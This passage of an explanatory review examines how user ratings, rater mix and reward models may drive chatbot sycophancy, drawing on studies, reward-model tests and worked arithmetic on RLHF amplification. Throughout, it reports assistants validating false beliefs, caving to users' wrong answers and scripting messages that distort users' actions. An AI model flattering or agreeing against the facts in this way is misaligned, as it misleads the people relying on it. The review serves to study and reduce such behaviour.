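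The preference doesn't seem to wear off quickly. In a separate three-week study, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned 1,364 people to one of the three assistants or to no assistant. Those with an assistant had 12 conversations about situations in which uncritical support could do harm, such as neglecting sleep or refusing to help someone. People with the sycophantic assistant kept rating their conversations as more helpful than people with the other two did, even though they ended up slightly less satisfied with their social lives than people with the neutral one. A thumbs-up at the end of a conversation would reflect how helpful it seemed, but not the difference in social satisfaction.

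### More agreement than the default

The chatbots people use already agree with them a good deal. Naveed and Fain, of Duke University, tested how approval changes when a chatbot becomes more or less agreeable than usual. They randomly assigned 200 people to one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini: the default, one told to put accuracy first, one mildly sycophantic and one strongly sycophantic. Everyone discussed the same three policies with their version: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics.

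People rated the accuracy-first version lower than the default on five-point scales, by 0.78 points for respect, 0.64 for satisfaction and 0.52 for trust after statistical adjustment. It also scored lower than both sycophantic versions on respect and satisfaction. But neither sycophantic version scored significantly higher than the default on any of these measures, and the default had the highest average satisfaction, at 4.41.

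Participants liked the strongly sycophantic version no better than the default, which counts against the idea that every increase in agreement earns more approval. In a separate factual test, where a simulated user kept pushing wrong answers, the strongly sycophantic version gave in almost completely. It finished with 8.7% of its answers correct, against 59.6% for the default and 81.9% for the accuracy-first version. Participants were discussing opinions and didn't see those errors, so nobody knowingly preferred a chatbot that was wrong.

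Approval may level off once an assistant is agreeable enough. That would fit the choice experiment too, because Ibrahim and colleagues compared sycophancy with an assistant they had made less affirming than usual, while the Duke study compared it with a default that was already fairly agreeable. The Duke study could also have missed a small gain, because it had only about 50 people per version and margins of error of roughly a quarter of a point.

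The accuracy-first version's lower ratings do not appear to reflect worse help. In a second study, 198 people wrote two emails, got feedback from one of the four versions and revised their drafts. The drafts improved by similar amounts with all four versions. People who used the accuracy-first version added the most words, but their final emails were no better or worse than anyone else's.

### What Claude's users approved

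Experiments recruit and pay people to give ratings, whereas developers learn from users who rate responses voluntarily. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al., 2026), which has the same lead author as the 2023 study, sampled more than 500,000 interactions that Claude users had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. The study used an AI classifier to identify conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, then compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in those conversations with the share overall.

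All three kinds drew more thumbs up than average, and the pattern held across subjects from relationships to health. The first kind, distorted beliefs, bears most closely on validation. In a larger sample of ordinary conversations, the study found that sycophantic validation was the most common way Claude risked distorting beliefs, and that fabrication was rare. Distorted actions, by contrast, usually involved Claude writing a complete script, such as a message to a partner, that the user then sent. Users may approve of a ready-made message just because it saved them the trouble of writing one.

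The classifier also identified conversations in which the harm seemed to have happened already. Users who had adopted false beliefs gave more thumbs up than average. Users who had acted against their own values on Claude's advice, or adopted its value judgements, gave substantially fewer. The researchers' explanation is that the second group often realised what had happened and regretted it, while the first group still believed what Claude had told them.

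That is plausible, but some of the contrast comes from how the classifier works. It can detect an adopted belief only from what the user writes, and the study's examples include "you've opened my eyes" and thanks to Claude for saving the day. Its examples of harmful actions include users writing that they instantly regretted a message. Sorting conversations by whether the user sounds grateful or regretful will almost inevitably produce different ratings. The finding for conversations with only the potential for harm avoids most of this problem, because a conversation can count without the user saying they changed their mind.

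All of these figures share two familiar weaknesses of thumbs ratings. Each thumb covers a whole conversation, and nobody knows how the same person would have rated an answer that challenged them. The researchers make a modest claim that holds despite both weaknesses: if users had noticed and disliked these answers, they should have rated them lower, but they rated them higher.

### Whether the reward model learned it

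Users' preferences don't automatically carry over to the model that scores answers. To check whether they do, Sharma and colleagues built 360 artificial conversations in which a user asks the assistant, for example, to confirm a claim or say what to do. They started with 3,600 candidates and kept the 360 that most often drew disempowering answers from a Claude model instructed to give them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 answers to each conversation, and another model labelled which answers supported disempowerment.

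The team then applied best-of-N with a standard Anthropic reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, and looked at how the chosen answers changed as N grew. Suppose half of all answers are disempowering. If the reward model's scores are unrelated to disempowerment, the chosen answer will be disempowering half the time, whatever N is. If the model always scores disempowering answers lower, the chosen answer will be disempowering only when every candidate is, which happens one time in 16 with four candidates and almost never with 32.

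The standard reward model behaved much like the indifferent one. Using it to choose from up to 32 answers neither reduced the share of disempowering answers nor raised it substantially. This is reassuring, since a reward model that had simply learned to reproduce users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings might have raised the share. But a model trained for honesty and harmlessness should have scored these answers lower, so the result is weaker evidence that it works as a safeguard. The reward model might also favour validation in some conversations and penalise it in others, and these preferences would cancel out in the average.

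The 2023 study found something similar in the reward model for Claude 2. When the researchers used it to pick the best of up to 32 answers, two kinds of sycophancy became rarer, giving in to a user's suggested answer and repeating a user's mistake. But the chosen answers were still more sycophantic than those it picked when the researchers added a request for truthfulness to the start of the conversation. The reward model could therefore select less sycophantic answers when prompted, and by default it gave truth too little weight.

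### Agreement or bluntness

The experiments may show that people reward agreement itself, or that they mark down disagreement because chatbots tend to deliver it badly.

Neither the Duke study nor the Claude ratings can show whether people rate validation more highly. The Duke study's instructions changed tone and agreement together, and the Claude ratings include no polite disagreement to compare with the validation.

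The first of the *Science* experiments comes closer, because it varied tone and agreement separately. Half the replies sounded like a close friend and half like a machine, whether or not they agreed with the user. According to the preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, agreeing with people in a machine-like tone raised their willingness to return by 0.83 points on a seven-point scale. With a friendly tone, the gain was 0.57 points smaller, or about a quarter of a point, and agreement no longer increased moral trust, meaning belief in the chatbot's integrity. So when a reply told people they were wrong, a friendly tone made up for most of the loss seen with a machine-like one. The evidence on willingness to return is weak, because its confidence interval only just excludes zero, and the paper reports no such effect of tone on ratings of quality.

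The reward model for Claude 2 also scored corrections differently depending on how they were written. When Sharma and colleagues compared a persuasive sycophantic answer with a correction that gave no explanation, the sycophantic answer scored higher for 95% of the misconceptions. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually scored higher than the sycophantic answer, although for the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still won 45% of the time. An explanation makes a correction more useful as well as more polite, so these results don't isolate the effect of tone, but they suggest that curtness makes a correction much less appealing.

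The choice experiment is the best evidence that agreement itself appeals to people. Its neutral assistant didn't contradict anyone and had the same instructions on tone as the sycophantic one, but most people still preferred the sycophantic one. This evidence is slightly weakened by a second step the researchers used to remove validating language from the neutral assistant's answers, which may have removed some warmth as well.

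On balance, people probably reward agreement itself, and they also penalize disagreement more than they would if chatbots were better at disagreeing. Teaching a chatbot to disagree kindly would probably recover some of the lost approval, perhaps much of it, but a chatbot that sided with the user would still tend to score higher on personal matters.

### Ratings of beliefs about AI

None of the experiments varied what people believed about AI. Participants rated conversations about quarrels, personal dilemmas and public policy, so we can only guess whether someone who thinks their chatbot is conscious would rate a correction the same way as someone told they owe their sister an apology. The Claude ratings may include some from users who believe this. In its larger sample of conversations, the study summarised about 50 cases in which people had adopted distorted beliefs, with AI consciousness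 among the themes, but it gives no separate ratings for these cases.

The Meta audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues included a category for claims about the nature of AI, such as whether it has feelings or consciousness, what it can do and whether it has a special connection with the user. Where those claims were contested, the preferred answer leaned towards agreement by 11.1 points in Anthropic's data and 12.1 points in Chatbot Arena, but away from it by 3.2 points in Community Alignment. The first two figures are slightly above the averages for all claims in the same datasets, so those raters seem to have treated AI much like any other subject.

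The figures are rough. Only 3% to 9% of the prompts in each collection touched on the nature of AI, and the paper reports only that each figure rests on more than 100 comparisons. With 300 comparisons, half of them ties, the margin of error would be about eight points either way, enough that Community Alignment's result could be positive. The nature-of-AI category doesn't clearly cover predictions of catastrophe or the view that AI is all hype. It also combines users who believe a chatbot has feelings with users who insist it has none, so the figures can't show whether one group prefers agreement more than the other.

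## How raters differ and whose ratings get counted

People rate sycophantic answers a little higher on average, but the average doesn't show how that preference is distributed. The half-point gain in the live chats of *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* could come from every participant adding half a point, or from a quarter of them adding two points and the rest none. If mostly a minority prefers agreement, that preference can shape a chatbot only if the minority's ratings carry weight where the belief comes up, which is the second premise.

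### A small group on the right prompt

Suppose validation-seeking users prefer an agreeing answer to a correcting one 95% of the time, and everyone else prefers it 40% of the time. If validation-seeking users supply a fraction s of the ratings, the agreeing answer wins this share of comparisons:

$$P = 0.95s + 0.40(1 - s) = 0.40 + 0.55s$$

The last column of the table gives the difference in reward that a Bradley-Terry model would learn from each result.

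| Situation | Validation-seeking users' share of ratings | Agreeing answer wins | Reward difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are 5% of raters | 5% | 43% | −0.29 |
| They are 5% of raters and rate five times as often | 21% | 51% | +0.06 |
| They are 60% of the people asking | 60% | 73% | +0.99 |

With these hypothetical numbers, the agreeing answer comes out ahead once validation-seeking users supply more than 18% of the ratings. A group that makes up 5% of users exceeds that share if its members rate a little over four times as often as other people. It can also exceed that share without rating more often, on a prompt such as "my AI has woken up", because most people who write that believe it.

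A reward model learns to score answers from comparisons between answers to the same prompt, so the mix of raters on each prompt matters more than the mix overall. If prompts about awakened chatbots make up 1% of the data, and the answer that agrees with the user wins 73% of the time on those and 43% on everything else, the overall figure still rounds to 43%. A developer who checked only that figure would conclude that raters prefer corrections, and would miss the preference for agreement on the chatbot prompts.

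A reward model rarely sees many ratings of one exact prompt, so it also relies on ratings of similar prompts. This could help if people rate corrections highly on other subjects and the model learns that corrections are good in general. But it could also do harm. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that when a dataset is full of valid claims, raters may reward agreement for the right reason and the model may still learn that agreement itself earns reward. The model could then favor agreement on the prompt about the awakened chatbot, even if no validation-seeking user had ever rated it.

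A dataset with equal numbers of believers and sceptics can teach a reward model to agree with both. Their ratings would cancel out if they rated answers to the same prompts, but each rates the answers to their own prompt, such as "my AI has woken up" from a believer or "it's only autocomplete, isn't it?" from a sceptic. Shapira and colleagues describe the bias they study as a preference for endorsing whatever stance the prompt signals, so it can be present on both sides of a debate at once.

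### Who likes being agreed with

The gap in the example, 95% versus 40%, is very wide. It is much narrower in the best available comparison, which uses the openness labels from the audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues. When users of Chatbot Arena made a contested claim, the more agreeable answer won more often than it lost, by 18.8 percentage points if the user seemed closed to disagreement and by 6.0 points if the user seemed ambivalent. With ties split evenly, it won about 59% of the time with closed users and 53% with ambivalent ones.

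That understates the contrast, because in many of these comparisons neither answer clearly disagreed with the user. Still, the ambivalent users also leaned towards agreement. If that is typical, the minority matters less than the example implies, since it only strengthens a preference that most raters already have. Anthropic's crowdworkers showed a similar pattern, with margins of 19.5 and 11.7 points. In Community Alignment the order was reversed, with margins of 6.2 and 11.6 points.

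Researchers have mostly failed to find a type of person who especially likes sycophancy. Ibrahim and colleagues found that its effects were not concentrated among people with weak social ties, agreeable personalities or high prior trust in AI. In one of their experiments, 391 people discussed a personal situation with a sycophantic or a neutral assistant and then rated the support they had received. The sycophantic assistant scored higher on emotional support and on making people feel valued, and how often participants used AI had no detectable effect on these ratings.

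PsyPost's *Artificial intelligence flatters users into bad behavior* reports that the effects in the experiments published in *Science* held after controlling for age, gender, personality and familiarity with AI. This means that differences in who took part don't explain the average effect, but the effect could still be twice as large in one group as in another. For instance, *Alignment Without Understanding*, a 2025 paper on the causes of sycophancy, cites earlier work in which women often judged flattering feedback more favourably than men did. That finding is about praise, though, so it may not apply to agreement with a user's beliefs.

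Interviews and online discussions suggest that whether people welcome validation depends at least as much on the occasion as on the person. *I had nobody to turn to* (2026) asked LGBTQ+ people why they do or don't take health and relationship problems to chatbots. Some disliked the agreeableness, and one called chatbots "too pro-me". Others valued it, often because they lacked comparable support from people. One participant complained of pandering and another of a "yes man", yet both also found chatbots an affirming place to vent. Someone like that might give a validating reply a thumbs-up on a bad evening and a thumbs-down the next morning.

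The link to a lack of human support doesn't fully agree with the finding that social ties made no difference, but the two studies measured different things. The interviews recorded what people said they valued, while the experiments mostly tested how sycophancy changed people.

People's reactions may also change once they notice the flattery. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) analysed users' discussions of ChatGPT and found serious concern about sycophancy in about 9.5% of them. Some users lost motivation after realising that their confidence in a project rested on flattery. Others defended the behaviour as therapeutic. A rating given before a user notices the flattery stays in the log unless the user goes back to change it.

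Of the differences between raters, Community Alignment seems best suited to measuring culture, because it has annotators in five countries. On contested factual claims, its American annotators leaned away from agreement by 4.4 points, while the whole pool leaned towards it by 1.1, which would mean that annotators in the other four countries liked agreement more. The American figure is too uncertain to support conclusions about national differences, however, because it is based on 684 comparisons drawn from only about 228 choices and has a margin of error of at least five points.

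Some raters may not have a preference to measure. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that annotators' answers range from stable preferences, through weak ones that depend on how the question is asked, to responses that reflect no preference. This makes a result near 50% hard to interpret. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), people favoured sycophantic answers about half the time. They might all have been indifferent, or half might have loved flattery and half hated it, and a developer would want to respond differently in each case. AI judges favoured the sycophantic answers about 75% to 85% of the time, so replacing human raters with them doesn't remove the problem.

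Some of these studies recorded how much people trusted AI or how they felt about it, but none compared how people who believe chatbots are conscious and people who doubt it rate the same answers. The ratings gap between believers and everyone else on a prompt about chatbot consciousness could therefore be close to the one in the example or far smaller.

### Raters under strain

A rater's judgments may also change from one week to the next. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) propose that annotators who work under sustained stress, or who read a lot of distressing material, start to prefer answers that validate feelings right away and delay any advice.

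The calculation has the same form as the worked example. If a fraction f of the ratings comes from annotators in such a state, and the state shifts their preference by δ, the pooled preference moves by f × δ. With 20% of ratings affected and a shift of 15 percentage points, an even split becomes 53% to 47%, which gives the validating answer a reward advantage of about 0.12. Hiring more annotators under the same conditions doesn't remove the shift, because it is in one direction and doesn't average out.

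Shared conditions also make the data look more solid than they are. Imagine 1,000 annotators in groups of 200, each group with the same employer and the same queue of material. If the correlation between members of a group is 0.1, the standard formula for clustered surveys gives

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{1000}{1 + 199 \times 0.1} \approx 48$$

independent annotators. High agreement between them would then be poor evidence that they were judging the answers well, since they could all be tired in the same way.

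The idea that psychological strain changes annotators' preference ratings is still a hypothesis. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk say they have no direct evidence for it, and the evidence for the strain itself comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling. They make five predictions to test the idea. The most direct is that an annotator will favour unconditional validation more as their exposure to distressing content grows, but checking this requires access to a company's internal records.

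Outsiders could test the others on finished models. The effect should be strong on prompts about crisis or loneliness and nearly absent on neutral ones, whereas a general push for a warm tone would raise validation on both. Models trained with different workforces should differ most on the distressing prompts. On those prompts, an affected model should devote more of its answer to validating the user and less to redirecting them, and in borderline cases it should lean towards support over a stock refusal. A company that deliberately designed its chatbot to comfort people could produce much the same pattern, so even a positive result wouldn't prove that tired annotators were responsible.

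It seems more plausible that emotional state affects users' ratings than annotators'. An annotator's state has to last across many unrelated prompts to have a noticeable effect. A frightened user writes a prompt that reflects their fear and rates the answer while still frightened, so their emotional state is linked to the subject of the prompt.

### Who leaves a rating

Rating habits matter as much as tastes, but published figures on what share of users ever leave feedback are hard to find. Meta's data gives a rough idea of how rare feedback can be, with about one "Love" reaction per thousand messages. If all users reacted at that rate, someone who gets 30 replies a day would give about one "Love" a month. The average would be the same if 1% of users gave a "Love" to every tenth message and nobody else ever gave one, but then the chatbot would be learning from only that 1%.

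It isn't known whether validation-seeking users rate more often than others, so the factor of five in the example is an assumption. They may, because people who enjoy a chatbot's agreement are more willing to come back, which gives them more chances to rate, while those who can't stand flattery may leave and stop rating. The mix of raters may then change over time, including among Claude's users.

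PsyPost's *Narcissistic individuals are more prone to problematic use of generative AI* describes a survey that linked heavy, problematic use to narcissism, a trait that includes a strong need for admiration. The survey didn't look at ratings. Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment found no link between frequency of use and ratings of support, which suggests that heavy users may not rate differently from others. If they have ordinary tastes, their extra ratings add volume without adding much bias.

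A developer could settle the matter with fairly little effort by asking a random sample of users to rate answers and comparing the results with unprompted ratings. Limiting the number of ratings per account would address the most prolific raters, but not the 60% of people on the awakening prompt who each rate once.

### The author-coupling conjecture

If the problem comes from people who hold a false belief rating answers to their own prompts, a developer could ask someone else to rate them, which Shapira and colleagues conjecture would help. They suggest two reasons why raters might reward agreement with a false belief. A rater may find the agreeing answer kinder or more supportive without sharing the belief, or may share it and favour the answer that matches, which they call self-agreement.

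Raters' preference for answers that agree with them should be strongest when they rate answers to their own prompts. If this effect is large, training on those ratings will produce more sycophantic reward models and chatbots than training on ratings from independent raters. In the worked example, people who write "my AI has woken up" choose the agreeing answer 73% of the time. A random sample of raters, 5% of them validation-seeking, chooses it 43% of the time when shown the same pairs of answers.

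Independent raters would help less with common misconceptions, because many of them would share the user's belief. This may be a problem for the claim that AI is all hype, but probably not for the claim that one particular chatbot has woken up. Independent raters could also still reward kindness, so using them would remove only part of the bias at best.

Nobody seems to have published a direct test of the conjecture. Shapira and colleagues state it, but their experiments used existing reward models and didn't vary who had supplied the ratings. The nearest evidence is an audit by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, which wasn't designed to test it. Anthropic's crowdworkers and Chatbot Arena's visitors both judged replies in conversations where they played the user, but the visitors favoured agreement with invalid moral claims far more than the crowdworkers did.

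The margin for agreement also varied with the stakes. It was larger for high-stakes claims than for low-stakes ones in Chatbot Arena (16.3 points against 7.8) but smaller among Anthropic's crowdworkers (2.9 against 12.5). One reading is that writing the prompt has little effect on a rater's preference for agreement unless the rater means what the prompt says. Someone paid to play a user loses nothing by accepting correction on a serious matter. This reading is tentative, because the two collections also differ in their instructions, their subjects and the chatbots that wrote the answers, any of which could explain the gap.

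A proper test would collect prompts from real users and show the same two answers to the user who wrote each prompt and to a stranger. Researchers would train one reward model on the users' choices and another on the strangers', then compare the two models' reward gaps (the average reward for answers that agree with the user minus the average for answers that correct the user). Asking the strangers what they believe would show how much of any difference comes from raters preferring answers that match their own beliefs. No such experiment has appeared, which is a little surprising because it would be modest by the field's standards.

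### What an average win rate hides

Whoever the raters are, standard training pools them as if they were one person. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, worked out what the pooling does. They use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a rating but that the reward model can't see, such as who the rater is, what they believe or what mood they are in. They proved that, with unlimited data and evenly sampled pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count:

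$$\text{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|A|}\sum_{b \in A} P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

Here A is the set of possible answers, and the probability covers all raters together. An answer's Borda count, named after an old voting rule, is its average win rate against the alternatives. With only two answers, it amounts to a majority vote.

An average win rate does not measure how strongly people prefer one answer to another. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Suppose mentioning the grant lowers satisfaction by one unit for 80% of users and raises it by twenty units for the other 20%. Average satisfaction rises by 3.2 units, but the answer that mentions the grant loses 80% of its comparisons, so training teaches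 the chatbot to leave the grant out.

Pooling seems to give a chatbot some protection from a minority with strong preferences. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany et al., 2025) argues that a single chatbot serving many types of user should maximise their average reward, which takes strength of preference into account. Fewer validation-seeking users would then be needed to make the chatbot favour agreement. If validation-seeking users choose agreement over a correction 95% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model implies that they value it 2.94 points above a correction. If other users choose it 40% of the time, they value it 0.41 points below. Agreement then has the higher average reward once validation-seeking users make up 12% of raters, compared with 18% under pooled win rates. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most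 extreme preferences could be dangerous.

The win rate also depends on which other answers are in the comparison. Shirali and colleagues give an example with three answers and two equally common types of user. One type strongly prefers the first answer and the other strongly prefers the second. Raising the third answer's share of the data from 2% to 4% changes which of the other two ranks higher, even though nobody's preferences have changed. A developer could therefore alter how a reward model ranks an agreeing answer and a correction by generating more of a third kind of answer, and collecting more ratings wouldn't fix the problem.

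Pooling can also favour compromise. In another of their examples, one type of user wants long summaries, another wants short ones, and a third slightly prefers a medium length. The medium summary gets the highest Borda count, although users would be happier on average with either of the others. If believers, sceptics and mildly curious people all rate answers to a neutral question such as "are you conscious?", the same arithmetic can favour "nobody knows", which happens to be a sensible answer. When the prompt reveals what the user believes, believers and sceptics rate answers to separate prompts, so the pressure to compromise goes away.

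Under Borda count, voters can also gain by misreporting their preferences, a weakness familiar from elections. A user who wanted chatbots to claim consciousness could lower the average of the most popular careful answer by voting against it even when he thought the alternative was worse. Few users are likely to do this, but the honest ones are enough to cause a bias.

Finally, pooled data don't show who gave each rating. Bahlous-Boldi, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Pareto Optimal Learning from Preferences with Hidden Context*, note that a rater's identity stays the same across ratings, but a model that pools each answer's ratings can't link those from the same person. One user who rewards agreement on 50 prompts then looks the same as 50 users who each did so once. Siththaranjan and colleagues and Shirali and colleagues show that anonymous comparisons, however many there are, can't in general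 reveal the average reward across raters. Distributional preference learning, which estimates a spread of scores for each answer, can at least flag answers that divide people. To find out whether the same people keep rewarding agreement, a developer has to keep a record of who gave each rating.

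## How a bias in ratings makes a model more agreeable

In the invented example of people who write "my AI has woken up", raters choose the agreeing answer over the correcting one 73% of the time. A chatbot trained on their ratings could end up agreeing far more or far less often than that, depending on how often it agreed before training and how strongly training optimizes for the ratings. Shapira and colleagues worked out how these quantities are related with a little algebra.

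### The arithmetic of amplification

The training objective, average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y|x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}$$

The trained model's probability of writing answer y is the starting probability times e^(β × reward), divided by Z(x), where β is the pressure. Z(x) is the sum of these products over all possible answers, so dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer's reward is a point higher than another's, training multiplies the ratio of its probability to the other's by e^β, which is about 2.7 at a pressure of 1 and 20 at a pressure of 3.

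Now sort the possible answers to one prompt into those that agree with the user's false belief and those that correct it. The starting model agrees with probability p. Let m₁ be the average of e^(βr) among the agreeing answers, counting each answer in proportion to how often the starting model writes it, and let m₀ be the same average among the corrections. After training, the agreeing answers have a total weight of p × m₁ and the corrections (1 − p) × m₀, so the new probability of agreement p′ satisfies

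$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p} \times \frac{m_1}{m_0}$$

Training multiplies the odds of agreement by m₁/m₀, where m₁ is the average exponential reward of agreeing answers and m₀ is that of corrections. Agreement therefore rises if m₁ is larger than m₀, falls if it is smaller, and stays the same if they are equal.

The derivation applies to any behaviour that raters tend to prefer, such as length or warmth. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk sketch a similar argument about the comforting answers that annotators under strain might favour.

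In the simplest case, all agreeing answers earn one reward, all corrections earn another, and m₁/m₀ is the exponential of pressure times the gap between the two rewards. A 73% win rate gives a gap of about 0.99. The table shows what happens to a model that agreed 30% of the time before training. The middle row uses a measured win rate of about 59%, which is how often Chatbot Arena users who seemed closed to disagreement preferred the more agreeable answer on contested claims.

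| Agreeing answer wins | Reward gap | Agreement at pressure 1 | Agreement at pressure 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | +0.99 | 54% | 89% |
| 59% | +0.36 | 38% | 56% |
| 43% | −0.29 | 24% | 15% |

A model that started at 50% would agree 73% of the time at pressure 1, matching the raters, and 95% of the time at pressure 3. Strong pressure therefore makes the model agree almost every time, even though about a quarter of the ratings go against agreement. It exaggerates a preference for corrections in the same way, as the bottom row shows.

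These values of β are illustrative. Doubling every reward has the same effect as doubling β, so a value of β means little without the scale of the rewards, and companies rarely publish either. A second reward signal also changes the result. If a developer adds an accuracy score that favours corrections by 1.2 points, the gap of 0.99 becomes −0.21 and agreement falls.

### When the average gap misleads

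Real rewards vary within each group of answers, and the exponential gives most weight to the highest. Shapira and colleagues construct a case in which this reverses the result. Every agreeing answer earns a reward of 1, while most corrections earn 0 and a few earn much more. If 5% of the corrections earn 3, the average correction earns only 0.15, and at pressure 1 a model that began by agreeing 30% of the time agrees 37% of the time. At pressure 2 it agrees only 13% of the time, because training has made the high-reward corrections common. A few agreeing answers with very high rewards could have the opposite effect.

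The reward gap between agreeing and correcting answers comes only from comparisons of one against the other. When a rater compares two agreeing answers, her choice may train the reward model to favor better writing, but it doesn't raise the reward for agreement above the reward for correction. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap equals the average log-odds of an agreeing answer beating a correcting one (the logarithm of the ratio of its chance of winning to its chance of losing).

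Log-odds grow without limit in magnitude as a win rate approaches 0% or 100%, so a few very strong preferences can outweigh many mild ones. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, while the other 10% are fawning and win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers win 54% of the comparisons overall, yet their average reward is about 0.09 lower than that of corrections.

That negative gap keeps the chatbot from becoming more agreeable only under very weak pressure. At pressure 1, agreement in this example rises from 30% to 37%, because training removes the grovelling answers and keeps the agreeable ones that raters liked. A developer who checked only the average gap would have expected agreement to fall.

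All this assumes the Bradley-Terry model fits the ratings, but ratings pooled from people who disagree generally won't fit it exactly. Shapira and colleagues give an example with four answers in which the ratings are biased towards agreement but the fitted reward is biased slightly against it. They show that the raters' bias is sure to carry over to the fitted reward when that bias is large compared with the reward model's errors in predicting these comparisons.

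The change in agreement also depends on the starting model. It is proportional to p(1 − p), which is close to zero for a model that almost always or almost never agrees. With the gap of 0.99, a chatbot that agreed once in a thousand times would agree only about 2% of the time even at pressure 3.

Best-of-N produces a similar drift, but it uses only the ranking of the rewards. If a model agrees 30% of the time and every agreeing answer scores even slightly higher than every correction, the best of four answers will agree 76% of the time, because a correction is chosen only when all four answers are corrections. If every correction scores higher instead, the figure is under 1%. In practice the scores overlap, so the shift is smaller.

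### Which way existing reward models lean

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement, using three public models that ranged from about 0.4 to 7 billion parameters and were all trained on human comparisons. They took questions from sets of trivia and common misconceptions. In some prompts the user suggested a wrong answer while admitting uncertainty, and in others the user objected to the chatbot's first answer and asked if it was sure. For each prompt, a chatbot wrote 64 answers when told to support the user and 64 when told to be accurate, and the reward models scored all 128.

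Agreeing answers had the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, slightly more often when the user objected. On most prompts, the reward models favoured the correction, so training a chatbot on their scores should make it less sycophantic on those prompts. Readers could easily miss this because the paper is titled *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*.

The team then tested whether the gap predicts behaviour by applying best-of-N to a different chatbot's answers. As N grew, the chosen answers became more sycophantic on prompts with a positive gap and less sycophantic on prompts with a negative gap. This result was partly guaranteed, because the same reward model produced the prediction and selected the answers. But since the answers came from a different chatbot, the test does show that a gap measured on one model's writing also applies to another's.

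They also compared the second chatbot with a version that had gone through reinforcement learning, which was more sycophantic. Average agreement can rise even if most prompts have a negative gap. Suppose 65 prompts start at 10% agreement and fall to 4%, while 35 prompts start at 40% and rise to 70%. The average then rises from about 21% to 27%, because the prompts where agreement was already rare had little room to fall. However, the comparison covers only one pair of models and can't show what in the training caused the difference.

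Tone may have inflated the 30% to 40% figure. Instructions to support the user tend to produce encouraging prose, which a reward model may score higher for its tone alone, and the team didn't control for length or sentiment. On the other hand, some of the wrong guesses were tentative, and more confident ones might have produced a different result.

Other reward models vary more than these three did. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports how often five reward models switched from the right answer to a wrong one the user had suggested. The rates ranged from 12% for an 8-billion-parameter model on one question set to 87% for a much smaller model on grade-school mathematics. In one family, the larger model switched less often than the smaller one on all four question sets. Shapira and colleagues found no benefit from size, so the choice of reward model may matter more than their results suggest.

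None of these experiments varied the ratings, so the third premise, that reward models learn a preference for agreement from raters, has less direct support than the fourth. The best evidence for it is still the 2023 finding that annotators favoured answers matching a user's views, along with evidence that reward models sometimes do the same. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a similar result with an AI judge. Google's Gemma judged answers by the written principles Anthropic publishes for Claude, and a reward model was fitted to Gemma's preferences. The principles discourage sycophancy, but the fitted reward gave it a positive weight.

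Bhattacharjee and colleagues came closer to testing the fourth premise by changing what an AI judge rewarded and measuring agreement during training. They chose 20 values linked to several forms of sycophancy. For each value, they trained one model with a judge that emphasised it and another with a judge that suppressed it. After 10 steps, the emphasised versions produced 0.34 percentage points more inappropriate agreement. After 250 steps, the difference was 1.07 points, and the emphasised version produced more in all 20 pairs. The effect is small, but it grew with training, as the theory predicts.

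The theory assumes unlimited ratings, a reward model that can assign any score to any answer, and training that reaches the exact optimum. Real training only approximates these conditions, and a chatbot can also exploit errors in the reward model that are unrelated to the raters. The theory therefore predicts the direction of a change more reliably than its size, and the experiments checked only the direction.

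### Agreement that comes before ratings

Several studies from late 2026 suggest that ratings aren't the main source of sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three open models whose developers had released a copy from each stage of training, including pretraining, fine-tuning on example conversations and preference training. On each of three sycophancy tests, every model's fine-tuned copy already scored at least 92% as high as its preference-trained copy. Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average.

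In one of the tests, models answer questions about politics, philosophy and AI research after the user has stated a view. The table shows how often each model's answers matched that view. Random answers would match about half the time.

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71% | 92% | 92% | 92% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 72% | 80% | 82% | 94% |
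| Tülu 3 8B | 72% | 85% | 92% | 94% |

In SmolLM3 and Tülu 3, most of the rise comes before preference training. In OLMo 3, the largest jump comes after it, during reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, where the reward doesn't depend on anyone's approval.

These results count against the idea that sycophancy begins with ratings, but they provide little evidence about users' ratings in particular, because AI models wrote or judged most of the preference data in OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Human approval could have influenced these models indirectly through the fine-tuning examples, since frontier chatbots wrote many of them and had themselves been through preference training. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this. They scored one collection of human preferences for signs of sycophancy and found less than in the fine-tuning data, though they call that check preliminary.

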